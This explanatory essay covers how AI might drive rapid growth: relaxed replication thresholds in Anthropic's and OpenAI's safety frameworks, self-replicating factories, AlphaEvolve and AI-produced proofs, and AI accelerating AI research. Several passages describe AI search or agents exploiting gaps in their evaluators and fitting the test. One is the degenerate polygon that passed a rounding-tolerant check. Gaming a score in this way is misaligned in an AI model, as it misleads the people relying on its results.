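AI companies publish frameworks listing the model abilities that should trigger stronger precautions. Air and colleagues describe how Anthropic and OpenAI had changed theirs by May 2026. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally listed autonomous replication among the abilities that would require its third level of safeguards, ASL-3. In 2024 the company reclassified this ability as a "checkpoint", which didn't require ASL-3, and in 2026 removed it from the ASL-3 thresholds altogether.

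OpenAI made a similar change in the second version of its Preparedness Framework. It moved autonomous replication from its tracked abilities, which can delay a release, to a category for further research, so it can no longer delay one. Both companies relaxed their formal treatment of self-copying while test scores were rising steeply. The lack of confirmed real cases makes these changes easier to defend, but they leave less in writing about what either company would do if a model began to pass the tests under realistic conditions.

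## Robots and factories that build more of themselves

Copying an AI system doesn't increase the supply of computers, but machines that build more machines could. To assemble another robot, a robot needs motors, the motors need copper wire, and making the wire requires a mine, a smelter and a power plant. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, argues that individual robots probably won't be able to copy themselves, but that a whole set of factories might, with each one making parts for machines that make parts for other machines.

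### Closure

The self-replicating system would therefore be a network of mines, factories, power plants and robots. Its closure is the share of its inputs that it makes itself.

A high closure figure can be misleading. Suppose a robot weighs 60 kilograms, including 1 kilogram of computer chips. A network that makes everything except the chips has a closure of 98% by weight, but it can't produce a single working robot without outside chips. It could sell some of its output to buy them, but it can't keep growing faster than the chip supply does.

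The world economy makes all of its own inputs, but only with the labour of billions of people. Self-replicating industry would require machines to take over all of that labour.

The best-known attempt at a self-copying machine is RepRap, a 3D printer that Adrian Bowyer began developing at the University of Bath in 2005. In 2008 a RepRap printed the plastic parts for a second one. The printer can make roughly half of its own parts, not counting nuts and bolts. The owner has to buy the motors, electronics and metal rods and assemble the copy.

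In a much more ambitious NASA study in the summer of 1980, engineers sketched a solar-powered factory that would start from a 100-tonne "seed" on the Moon and turn lunar soil into a second factory in about a year. Nobody has built it, and even on paper the engineers expected to send some of the hardest parts to make, such as chips, from Earth.

Humanoid robots could raise closure fairly quickly if they worked well, because existing factories were designed around human bodies. So far their factory jobs have been narrow. In November 2025 the robot maker Figure reported that its humanoids had spent months loading sheet-metal parts for welding at a BMW plant in South Carolina. According to Musk, Tesla's Optimus still lacked training data in October 2026. Forethought estimated in May 2025 that manufacturers had made fewer than 100,000 humanoids in total, including companion robots that do no factory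 work.

### An estimate from factory accounts

Davidson and Hadshar expect an "industrial explosion" to have three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers. They estimate that better instructions could double each worker's output, better planning could triple a firm's output, and people moving into manual jobs could double the workforce. Together, these changes would increase physical output roughly tenfold. That seems optimistic, since ten times the output also requires far more material and probably more machines, however well people work.

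In the second stage, robots replace the workers, and the network can copy itself. The third stage is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines build things almost atom by atom. The main evidence for this stage is biological: fruit fly populations can double in days, and rat populations in about six weeks. But fruit flies have poor closure, because they get their complex molecules from food that other organisms made.

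For the start of the second stage, Forethought estimates a doubling time of about a year. One check compares the value of US manufacturers' buildings and equipment with the value they add in a year. In 2022 these were $5.4 trillion and $2.6 trillion (the note prints billions, evidently by mistake), so

$5.4 trillion ÷ $2.6 trillion per year ≈ 2.1 years.

If all of that value went into new factories and machines, manufacturing could pay for a second copy of its capital in about two years. The note then adjusts this figure to a year or less. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, and the robots that replace human labour cost money. But automated factories could run day and night, and better management by AI might cut the time by a factor of two to four.

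Two years is strictly a payback time rather than a doubling time. If each new machine went to work immediately, it would help to make others before the two years were up, and the stock would double in about 17 months. A more serious error probably runs in the other direction, because the figures cover manufacturing alone. Manufacturers buy ore, electricity and transport from industries with expensive capital of their own, and those industries would have to double too.

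In its second check, to which it gives less weight, Forethought considers a hypothetical humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of manual work a year, so it pays for itself in five months. Forethought lengthens this to one or two years to allow for building new factories, then shortens it to about a year because AI would replace the engineers and managers.

These adjustments are large relative to the estimated doubling time, which the note gives as on the order of a year in the main text but "a few years" at the end of the appendix. Over a decade, doubling every year multiplies the stock about a thousandfold, while doubling every three years multiplies it tenfold. The world's stock of robots took six years to double most recently, though people were building them and nobody was trying to reinvest everything in more robots.

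### Counting every industry

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, includes the mines and power plants. He applies input-output analysis to US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. That is good evidence for the method over five years, but in an economy that still had human workers.

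John von Neumann, whose self-copying machine was described earlier, also worked out how to find the fastest rate at which an economy can grow by reinvesting its output. A hypothetical economy with two industries, machines and electricity, can illustrate the method.

For every dollar of yearly output, each industry uses up 10 cents' worth of machines, through wear, and 10 cents' worth of electricity. It also needs machines that it keeps. A dollar of yearly machine output takes 80 cents' worth of installed machines, and a dollar of yearly electricity takes $1.60 worth. Two matrices hold these numbers, with a row for each product and a column for each industry that uses it:

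- A, the inputs used up, has rows (0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1).
- B, the capital needed per unit of yearly output, has rows (0.8, 1.6) and (0, 0). The second row is zero because neither industry keeps a stock of electricity.

Let x be the list of yearly outputs and g the growth rate. If nobody consumes anything, the economy either uses up its output or installs it as new capital:

x = Ax + gBx, which rearranges to (I − A)⁻¹Bx = (1/g)x.

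I is the identity matrix, which leaves x unchanged. The rearranged equation means that multiplying x by (I − A)⁻¹B changes its size but keeps its proportions. The factor by which the size changes is an eigenvalue of the matrix, and the largest one gives the growth rate:

g = 1 ÷ (largest eigenvalue of (I − A)⁻¹B).

Here (I − A)⁻¹B has rows (0.9, 1.8) and (0.1, 0.2), and its largest eigenvalue is 1.1. Output therefore grows at a rate of 1 ÷ 1.1 ≈ 0.91 a year and doubles in 0.69 ÷ 0.91 ≈ 0.76 years, or about nine months.

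Ordinary bookkeeping gives the same answer. The fastest-growing mix makes nine times as much machinery as electricity, for example $9 million and $1 million a year. Together, the two industries use up $1 million of machinery and all of the electricity, which leaves $8 million of new machines. They already have $8.8 million of machines installed (0.8 × 9 + 1.6 × 1), so their stock of machines grows at a rate of 8 ÷ 8.8, or about 0.91, a year.

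If every new machine takes six months to start work, the doubling time in this example rises from nine months to nearly thirteen, because a fast-growing economy loses a lot while its capital sits idle.

Binder gives the full calculation in *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* (2026), published on the forum LessWrong. It covers 398 existing industries and two new ones, one making robot bodies and one selling computing. Binder assumes factories run at an emergency pace taken from a Census Bureau survey. After allowing for construction delays and costlier mining, he gets a doubling time of 1.2 years, or nine months if every plant runs around the clock. If people consume part of the output, these times rise to about 2.2 and 1.2 years. The essay's headline result is a doubling roughly every year, or in well under two years with construction delays.

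The tables for other rich countries give similar rates, so the result isn't peculiar to the US economy. But the calculation leaves out trade. In effect, it assumes that US industry could make everything it now imports by methods much like those it already uses, which is a strong assumption about closure. Binder says he wrote the appendices, which hold most of the technical detail, with heavy help from Anthropic's Claude.

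A doubling every year applies to an economy that already makes mostly machinery, metals and buildings, whereas today's makes mostly consumer goods and services. In *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 2* (2026), Binder models the transition, starting on the day machines can do all the work. Energy output, which he considers the best single measure of the economy's size, takes about four years to double the first time and roughly two years the second. The robot population passes 20 million around year four and reaches hundreds of millions by year eight. Musk's forecast of a billion humanoids within ten years would therefore be hard to meet unless full automation began very soon.

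### Testing the premises

In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Grilo (2026) wrote that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". That seems right. The growth formula is sound, so the forecast depends on whether its premises hold.

Binder assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. He says current systems aren't close, and that his attempts to automate his own job failed. Many economists expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to growth. Binder replies that they are implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen, which is a claim about technology. He is right that this is the main disagreement, but his tables can't settle it because they assume AGI.

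He also argues that an AI system able to do every remote job could operate a robot. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, so machinery under skilled control can do difficult physical work. Robots lack that skill, and Musk's complaint about data suggests that it won't come automatically from progress in software. Forethought also expects physical work to be automated later than cognitive work, partly because data about physical tasks is expensive to collect.

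Binder argues that if machines could do nineteen of every twenty tasks, the workers freed from those tasks could move to the twentieth, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of people. This works if the remaining task is something like carrying boxes, but very few of the freed workers could repair the machines that make advanced chips without years of training.

The robots in Binder's essay cost $30,000 each. A robot that replaced a $30-an-hour worker around the clock would do about $260,000 of work a year and pay for itself in six weeks. Unitree already sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, but it can't yet replace a factory worker. Binder says that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips wouldn't affect growth significantly, but in his own results, at current operating hours, it lengthens the doubling time from about 15 months to just over two years.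 That is still very fast, but it cuts the growth rate by more than a third.

Computing costs are even less certain. Binder relies on Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain, which implies that one eight-chip server could replace about 130 workers. Carlsmith's plausible range spans a factor of 10,000, so varying the estimate tenfold tests only a small part of that range.

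A commenter on Part 1 objected that chip factories might be the main bottleneck because they are complex and slow to build. Binder, who posts as djbinder, replied that chips make up only a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, and that a larger chip industry could make up for long lead times. He conceded that he hadn't investigated this in detail and that the bottleneck could be hidden inside a larger sector. This is a weakness of the method. Input-output analysis handles countless individual transactions by sorting them into groups, as Scientific American (1951) explained. If one product in a group is very hard to make, the group's average cost won't show it. Another commenter suggested that production of older chips would be much easier to scale up than production of the most advanced ones, which would help if robots could run on older chips.

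The production methods in the tables date from 2017, and Binder thinks this makes his estimated doubling time too long. Companies chose those methods when labour was expensive, so they use a lot of machinery to save on workers. With cheap robot labour, a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers and few machines could be a better investment than a modern mill with five workers and many machines. In *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 3* (2026), he combines older methods, cheaper equipment and factories without offices, and estimates a doubling time of four to eight months. He calls these changes a "grab bag" of effects, and some depend on guesses about how flimsy equipment can be before it wears out too fast.

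Energy needs would slow this growth. Binder estimates that building enough capital for an economy four times as large, only two doublings, would use up most of the world's oil. Burning coal instead would be disastrous for the climate. Switching to solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would bring the doubling time closer to two years at present costs. One commenter pointed out that the four hours of battery storage in the model can't make solar power reliable, and Binder agreed. He shows in *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 4* (2026) that the economy can't grow faster than its slowest essential industry can pay back its own capital, so slow or expensive power plants would hold back all other industries.

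Rapid growth also requires demand for the output. A commenter on Part 1 asked, "Who is buying a car every other day?" Binder answers that people needn't buy most of the output, because companies and countries would reinvest to keep up with their rivals. An economy that reinvested only half its output would still double every 20 months. But he also expects capital to "flood in" at the start, and a good opportunity may not be enough to attract it. The MIT economist Ricardo Caballero models an AI boom in which overoptimistic investors carry the economy to a new, high level of capital. If they learn too early that prices are too high, the transition fails. His model, which isn't a reply to Binder, suggests that an economy could be capable of rapid growth and still not achieve it.

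The last premise is that governments will allow the building. Binder accepts that regulation will slow things down, though the faster estimates in Part 3 leave out all regulatory delays, including the years it can take to license a reactor. He doubts that regulation could stop an industrial explosion, because any country that allowed the robots would soon be far richer than its neighbours. "Someone would say yes," he writes. He may be right, but a country acting alone would probably start with poor closure, so it would need chips, machine tools and robots from countries that could refuse to sell them.

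## Algorithms and proofs found by machine search

AI systems have already found algorithms and proofs that experts accept as new. A computer can often test a new algorithm in seconds, whereas nobody can test a forecast about self-building factories without building such a factory.

### The search loop

Google DeepMind's FunSearch, from 2023, showed how a language model could contribute to mathematics even though most of its suggestions are wrong. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues describe how the model wrote short programs that construct answers, while a separate evaluator scored each answer. One problem was to choose as many points as possible from an eight-dimensional grid, with three positions per dimension, so that no three chosen points lie on a line. The largest set previously known had 496 points,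 and FunSearch found one with 512.

AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, uses stronger models and can rewrite much longer programs. The basic loop is the same:

```
collection = [(start_program, evaluate(start_program))]

repeat until the budget runs out:
    parents = choose good but varied programs from collection
    child   = language_model(task, parents)   # propose a change
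    score   = evaluate(child)                 # run it and measure
    if child is valid and scores well:
        add (child, score) to collection

return the best program in collection
```

If the loop kept only the top-scoring programs, the collection would soon fill with near-copies of one idea. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes two ways to prevent this. One is to develop several separate populations, or "islands". The other is to sort programs by features such as length and keep the best of each kind.

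People supply the task description, a starting program and the evaluator. Preparing these can take much longer than the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months refining their problems, because they often discovered a missing constraint only when they saw the first results.

A missing constraint matters because the search will exploit any gap between the score and what people want. Terence Tao, a mathematician who has used AlphaEvolve extensively, gave an example from geometry. He and his colleagues wanted a polygon in which every corner has four other corners at equal distances from it. Their evaluator treated distances as equal if they differed by no more than a tiny rounding error, so AlphaEvolve put many of the corners in almost the same place. The distances passed as equal, but the polygon was useless. Exact arithmetic closes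 this loophole. The simulation in the invented reactor example had the same kind of flaw because it treated thin fins as rigid, but no change of arithmetic would have fixed it.

### Saving one multiplication

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers. Multiplying a 2×2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) by one with rows (e, f) and (g, h) gives a 2×2 matrix whose top right entry is af + bh. Each of the four entries takes two multiplications, so the ordinary method uses eight.

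In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a method that uses seven. Two of his seven products add up to the top right entry:

a(f − h) + (a + b)h = af + bh.

This saves nothing by itself, but each of these products also helps compute another entry, and this kind of sharing removes one multiplication overall.

The letters can also stand for 2×2 blocks of a larger matrix. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of such blocks, so Strassen's method multiplies two of them with 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. Larger matrices can be split up in the same way again and again. When the side n is a power of 4, the total is

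n^(log 49 ÷ log 4) ≈ n^2.807.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices with only 48 multiplications, which lowers the exponent to log 48 ÷ log 4 ≈ 2.792. For matrices with 4,096 (4⁶) rows and columns, this cuts the number of multiplications by 12%, from 49⁶ (about 13.8 billion) to 48⁶ (about 12.2 billion). The practical gain is probably much smaller, if any, because these methods need extra additions and more data movement, and AI chips are designed to run the ordinary method fast. Theorists know methods with exponents below 2.38, but these are only faster for matrices far too large to use.

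AlphaEvolve found the 48 products indirectly, by improving a program that searched for them by numerical optimisation. The evaluator could then check the answer exactly, because the multiplication of two 4×4 matrices is fully described by 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 coefficients. If all of them match, the method works for every pair of 4×4 matrices.

The achievement is narrower than "the first improvement on Strassen in 56 years" suggests. Abraham Waksman published a method in 1970 that uses only 46 multiplications, but it requires xy to equal yx. That is true of numbers but not of matrix blocks, so his method can't be applied recursively to larger matrices. DeepMind's earlier AlphaTensor system reached 47 in 2022, but only for arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0.

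AlphaEvolve's method uses complex numbers, which include the square root of −1. Multiplying two complex numbers takes at least three ordinary multiplications, so at first the method offered no saving for matrices of ordinary numbers. About a month later, the mathematicians Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic converted it into a version that still uses 48 multiplications but needs no complex numbers.

Other groups have since built similar systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source version, matches or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmark problems. This suggests that much of the performance comes from the loop and the evaluator, and that a company can use them without exclusive access to one model. AlphaEvolve was still in use in 2026, including for the work on homomorphic encryption, a way to compute with data while it stays encrypted.

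### Savings in Google's data centres

The AlphaEvolve paper also reports less famous results that have saved Google money. A machine in a data centre may run out of memory while some of its processors sit idle. AlphaEvolve found a short rule for assigning jobs to machines so that less capacity is wasted. The evaluator was a simulator that used records of past workloads. Google then adopted the rule across its data centres, where it recovers on average 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources.

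AlphaEvolve also found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication used in training Google's Gemini models. That operation became 23% faster on average, but Gemini's total training time fell by only 1%. The two figures are consistent if the operation took roughly a twentieth of the training time. Such gains feed back into AI development, though 1% is small. All these figures come from Google, and outsiders can't easily check them. Still, Google was using both improvements in its operations, which puts them in the highest of the four grades of invention described earlier.

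### Proofs that a computer can check

A proof checker can serve as the evaluator in mathematics. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write a proof in enough detail for a computer to check every step. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, a small program called the kernel checks the proof using basic axioms of logic. The kernel could have a bug, so people have written versions of it in several programming languages, and a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another.

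Lean checks a proof only against the statement someone typed in. Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved, holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone typed "odd numbers" instead of "primes", Lean would accept an easy proof (add 1 to the odd number just below) that doesn't prove the conjecture. A person therefore has to compare the formal statement with the original problem.

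### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In May 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated disproof of a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points, and in August it published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Formal checking would not have revealed this, because it tests only whether a proof is correct.

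On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts covering 372 problems, all from an unreleased model. About 42% of the main results came with a complete Lean proof, or roughly 156 results if the percentage refers to the 372 problems. According to OpenAI's own breakdown, reported in *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), 63% of the problems are fully solved and another 27% are solved in special cases. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

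The first errors came to light within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. These are few errors for 722 manuscripts, but they include only those that people had found. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but expects some of the proofs not checked in Lean to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

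OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, so 372 would be a success rate of about 9%, or about 6% counting only the fully solved ones. But OpenAI published only the results it considered significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, so the true rate may be higher. Sutherland wants the company to publish the failed problems too, which would let outsiders see what the model can't do.

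The results were cheap to produce. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computing used per result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time, which Leech and colleagues very roughly convert to between $100 and $1,000. If that average leaves out the failed attempts, which outnumbered the published results by about ten to one, each success cost more, but probably still far less than a mathematician's salary for the time such a problem usually takes.

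### The famous problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven problems. By late November 2026, AI companies or their staff had claimed full or partial solutions to three of them.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One problem about them is whether an idealised fluid that starts out moving smoothly always stays smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite in a finite time. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI announced on 8 September that the speed can become infinite. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, about 10,000 agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, and another model spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean.

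The proof uses an outside force that pushes the fluid. Clay's rules allow this, but Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, calls it a controversial loophole. According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, Clay said that the problem had "apparently been settled" but that it wouldn't hurry its review, and OpenAI said it didn't intend to claim the prize.

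In *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians told NPR that they believed the proof was correct but had learned little from its 166 pages. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his team then found that the Lean code doesn't correspond to the written paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still thinks the code contains a valid solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. The result is therefore probably correct, but the Lean check doesn't show that the paper's proof is correct.

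The credit is disputed too. OpenAI began its effort after hearing rumours that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had solved a related problem. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had drawn on drafts that he and Alpöge had kept in its coding tool, and OpenAI denied it. On 20 November the pair claimed a stronger result, with no outside force. The data file needed to check a key step wasn't yet available, so nobody outside the team could fully verify their proof.

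OpenAI also claimed to have solved half of the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns equations that physicists use for three of the four fundamental forces. Its model had supposedly proved that the theory is mathematically sound, but not the second half, which is about the particles' masses. On 10 November a committee of five physicists accepted the proof after checking that the Lean code stated the right problem, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. OpenAI had chosen the committee, which somewhat weakens the endorsement. But the committee has published the code, about a million lines, so others can check that part themselves. The written proof remained unpublished, and the committee said it didn't fully understand it.

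The best-verified of these claims came from Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude. On 20 November he released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture that determines how far the count of prime numbers can stray from a standard estimate. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, far too many for anyone to read. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct on four grounds:

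- Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
- Dozens of people had compiled the code and got the same result.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was exactly the one in Mathlib.
- Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

This is very strong evidence, and it doesn't depend on trusting Alpöge, Anthropic or Claude. But it doesn't show that Claude can do such work alone, because Alpöge chose the approach and steered Claude towards a simpler version of the problem. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that Claude then supplied key steps that Alpöge admits he doesn't yet fully understand. Mathematicians had hoped a proof would explain why the hypothesis is true, and they still don't have that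 explanation.

### Why reactors are harder

A model that is usually wrong can still be useful if its proposals can be checked exactly. Suppose that one in 10,000 of its proposals is right. If the checker never accepts a wrong one, a company can test all 10,000 by computer and keep the one that works. But if the checker mistakenly passes 1% of the bad proposals, about 100 of them will remain along with the good one, and someone will have to use another method to find it. In reactor design, that method is a slow physical test of each candidate.

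The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis specifies exactly what a proof must show. Nobody can specify a good reactor part as completely, because engineers may not know every way a part can fail until one breaks, as with the cracked fins. Hindustan Times makes a similar point about materials science, which has nothing comparable to the proof checker Lean.

Google's scheduling rule is a more encouraging comparison because it was also evaluated in a simulator. But a company can try a scheduling rule on some of its machines, measure the result within days and switch back if it performs badly. An AI system might search reactor layouts just as quickly in simulation, but nobody can check the simulation by briefly running a reactor with an untested core.

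## Whether AI's improvements to AI feed on themselves

Building an AI model takes a lot of programming, so machine search suits AI research much better than it suits reactor design. AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1%, a small case of AI improving AI. Good's intelligence explosion requires a long series of such gains, each speeding up the search by more than enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding further gains.

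### Three loops

Forethought describes three feedback loops that could drive an explosion. In the software loop, AI systems improve training methods, training data and other software, and the resulting better AI improves them further. In the chip-design loop, AI systems design better chips, and the more capable AI systems that run on them design still better ones. In the chip-production loop, AI systems and robots build more chip factories, as part of the self-expanding industry described earlier.

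Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, who wrote the analysis, expect companies to automate software research first, because it happens entirely on computers and AI companies can train models on records of their own work. Chip designers' knowledge is harder to collect because they work at other companies and pass much of it on in person. Chip production would come last because it needs capable robots. Each loop would keep running as the next one started, so an explosion could still happen if the software loop were weak, though it would start slowly if it depended on new factories.

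They put the chance that a fully automated loop would accelerate by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip design, 80% for chip production and 90% for all three together. These rough judgements leave out obstacles such as regulation and war. They also assume that AI already does all the work in the loop, so the 90% is not the estimated chance that an explosion will happen.

### Returns against difficulty

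A feedback loop doesn't have to accelerate. Better software makes AI systems more useful for research, but researchers usually find the easy improvements first. A simple model can weigh one effect against the other. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that when A doubles, a company can train an equally good model with half the computation. Suppose that

growth rate of A = c × A^m,

where c is a constant. If m is positive, the extra help outweighs the rising difficulty and growth speeds up. If m is zero, A doubles at regular intervals. If m is negative, growth slows down even though AI is still improving AI.

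Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^m, so the next doubling takes 2^(−m) times as long. Suppose the first takes 12 months. With m = 0.2, the next two take 10.4 and 9.1 months. With m = −0.2, they take 13.8 and 15.8 months. The two cases would be hard to tell apart at first, but ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times as efficient, take under six years with m = 0.2 and about twenty with m = −0.2.

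With m = 0.2, the doubling times shorten so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into less than eight years. Real software would reach a limit first. Forethought estimates, with great uncertainty, that AI software could become about a trillion times more efficient before reaching that limit. The formula also ignores the time it takes to train each new model.

Nobody knows whether m is positive. Forethought cites an estimate that doubling the thinking put into research yields 1.2 doublings of software efficiency, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. If AI systems did all the research and doubling software efficiency doubled the thinking put into it, any figure above 1 would mean acceleration, but the range extends well below 1 as well as above it.

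### What the developers report

Most of the evidence comes from the AI companies. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the evidence as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases".

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would without AI, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems,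 points out in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

Anthropic also gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times. The results are useful for comparing models, but Anthropic cautions against reading 52 as a real gain in training speed, because the result depends on how much the starting program could be improved.

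A newer measure covers research as well as code. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic searched its internal records, including Slack messages, and rated its AI research on a six-level scale developed by Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks the technology. In August 2026 Claude "led" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. None of the work reached the top level, where AI chooses the problem and does the whole job alone. The 26% figure also doesn't measure Claude's share of the progress, because one decision about what to train may matter more than a hundred routine tasks.

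OpenAI has published less about results, but its use of agents has grown. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Spending is an input to research, and the company could be spending the money badly.

### Can agents choose the experiments?

Anthropic's most impressive research result is in alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. In a project it published in April 2026, a team of Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed and ran experiments, and shared their findings with one another.

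A score of 0% meant that a strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant that it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing.

The difference is big, but two people working for a week put in roughly 80 hours, a tenth of the agents' time. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models, as one would expect if some of the gain came from fitting the test, as with the fin shapes that performed best only in simulation.

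Anthropic tested judgement more directly, using 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn. It showed a model the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the model's next step to the researcher's in 51% of cases for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for Mythos Preview in April. This selection favoured the models because the researcher had chosen badly every time. On 127 other occasions, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the separate Claude preferred the model's suggestion only about 20% of the time. A tool that catches some of its users' mistakes is valuable, but these results don't show that Claude has better judgement than the researchers.

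### Why a lot of automation can bring a modest speed-up

In September, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the document of test results that accompanies a model) found no sustained doubling of overall progress attributable to AI. Although a model writes over 80% of the code, making that part of the job faster does not speed up the other parts.

Suppose researchers spend ten weeks on a project, with three weeks writing code, four waiting for experiments to finish, and three deciding what to try and interpreting the results. If AI writes the code ten times as fast, the project still takes 7.3 weeks, only about 1.4 times as fast. Even if writing the code took no time, the project would take seven weeks. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, and Anthropic says it has already run into an example, because people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

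METR, an outside group, has since looked for a speed-up in the models themselves. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. They used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and included results from unreleased models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

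*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic's own figure, in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, was 1.7. METR's is higher because it includes newer models.

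Earlier in the year, Todd suspected in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that one strong result might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute. METR reviewed Anthropic's compute data and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but stresses that this estimate is uncertain. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important stages of training, and that the gain came mostly from people working with AI.

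METR's numbers are compatible with the Opus 5.5 system card. Progress sped up to 1.9 times its earlier pace. If AI accounts for 80% of that increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times, a large effect but less than a doubling. Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

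### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Even a real doubling of the pace wouldn't show that m is positive. Progress should jump when AI first takes over part of the research, whatever happens afterwards, and a company may also be adding people and chips. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) notes that progress can speed up in calendar time even as each improvement takes more work, if enough contributors work in parallel.

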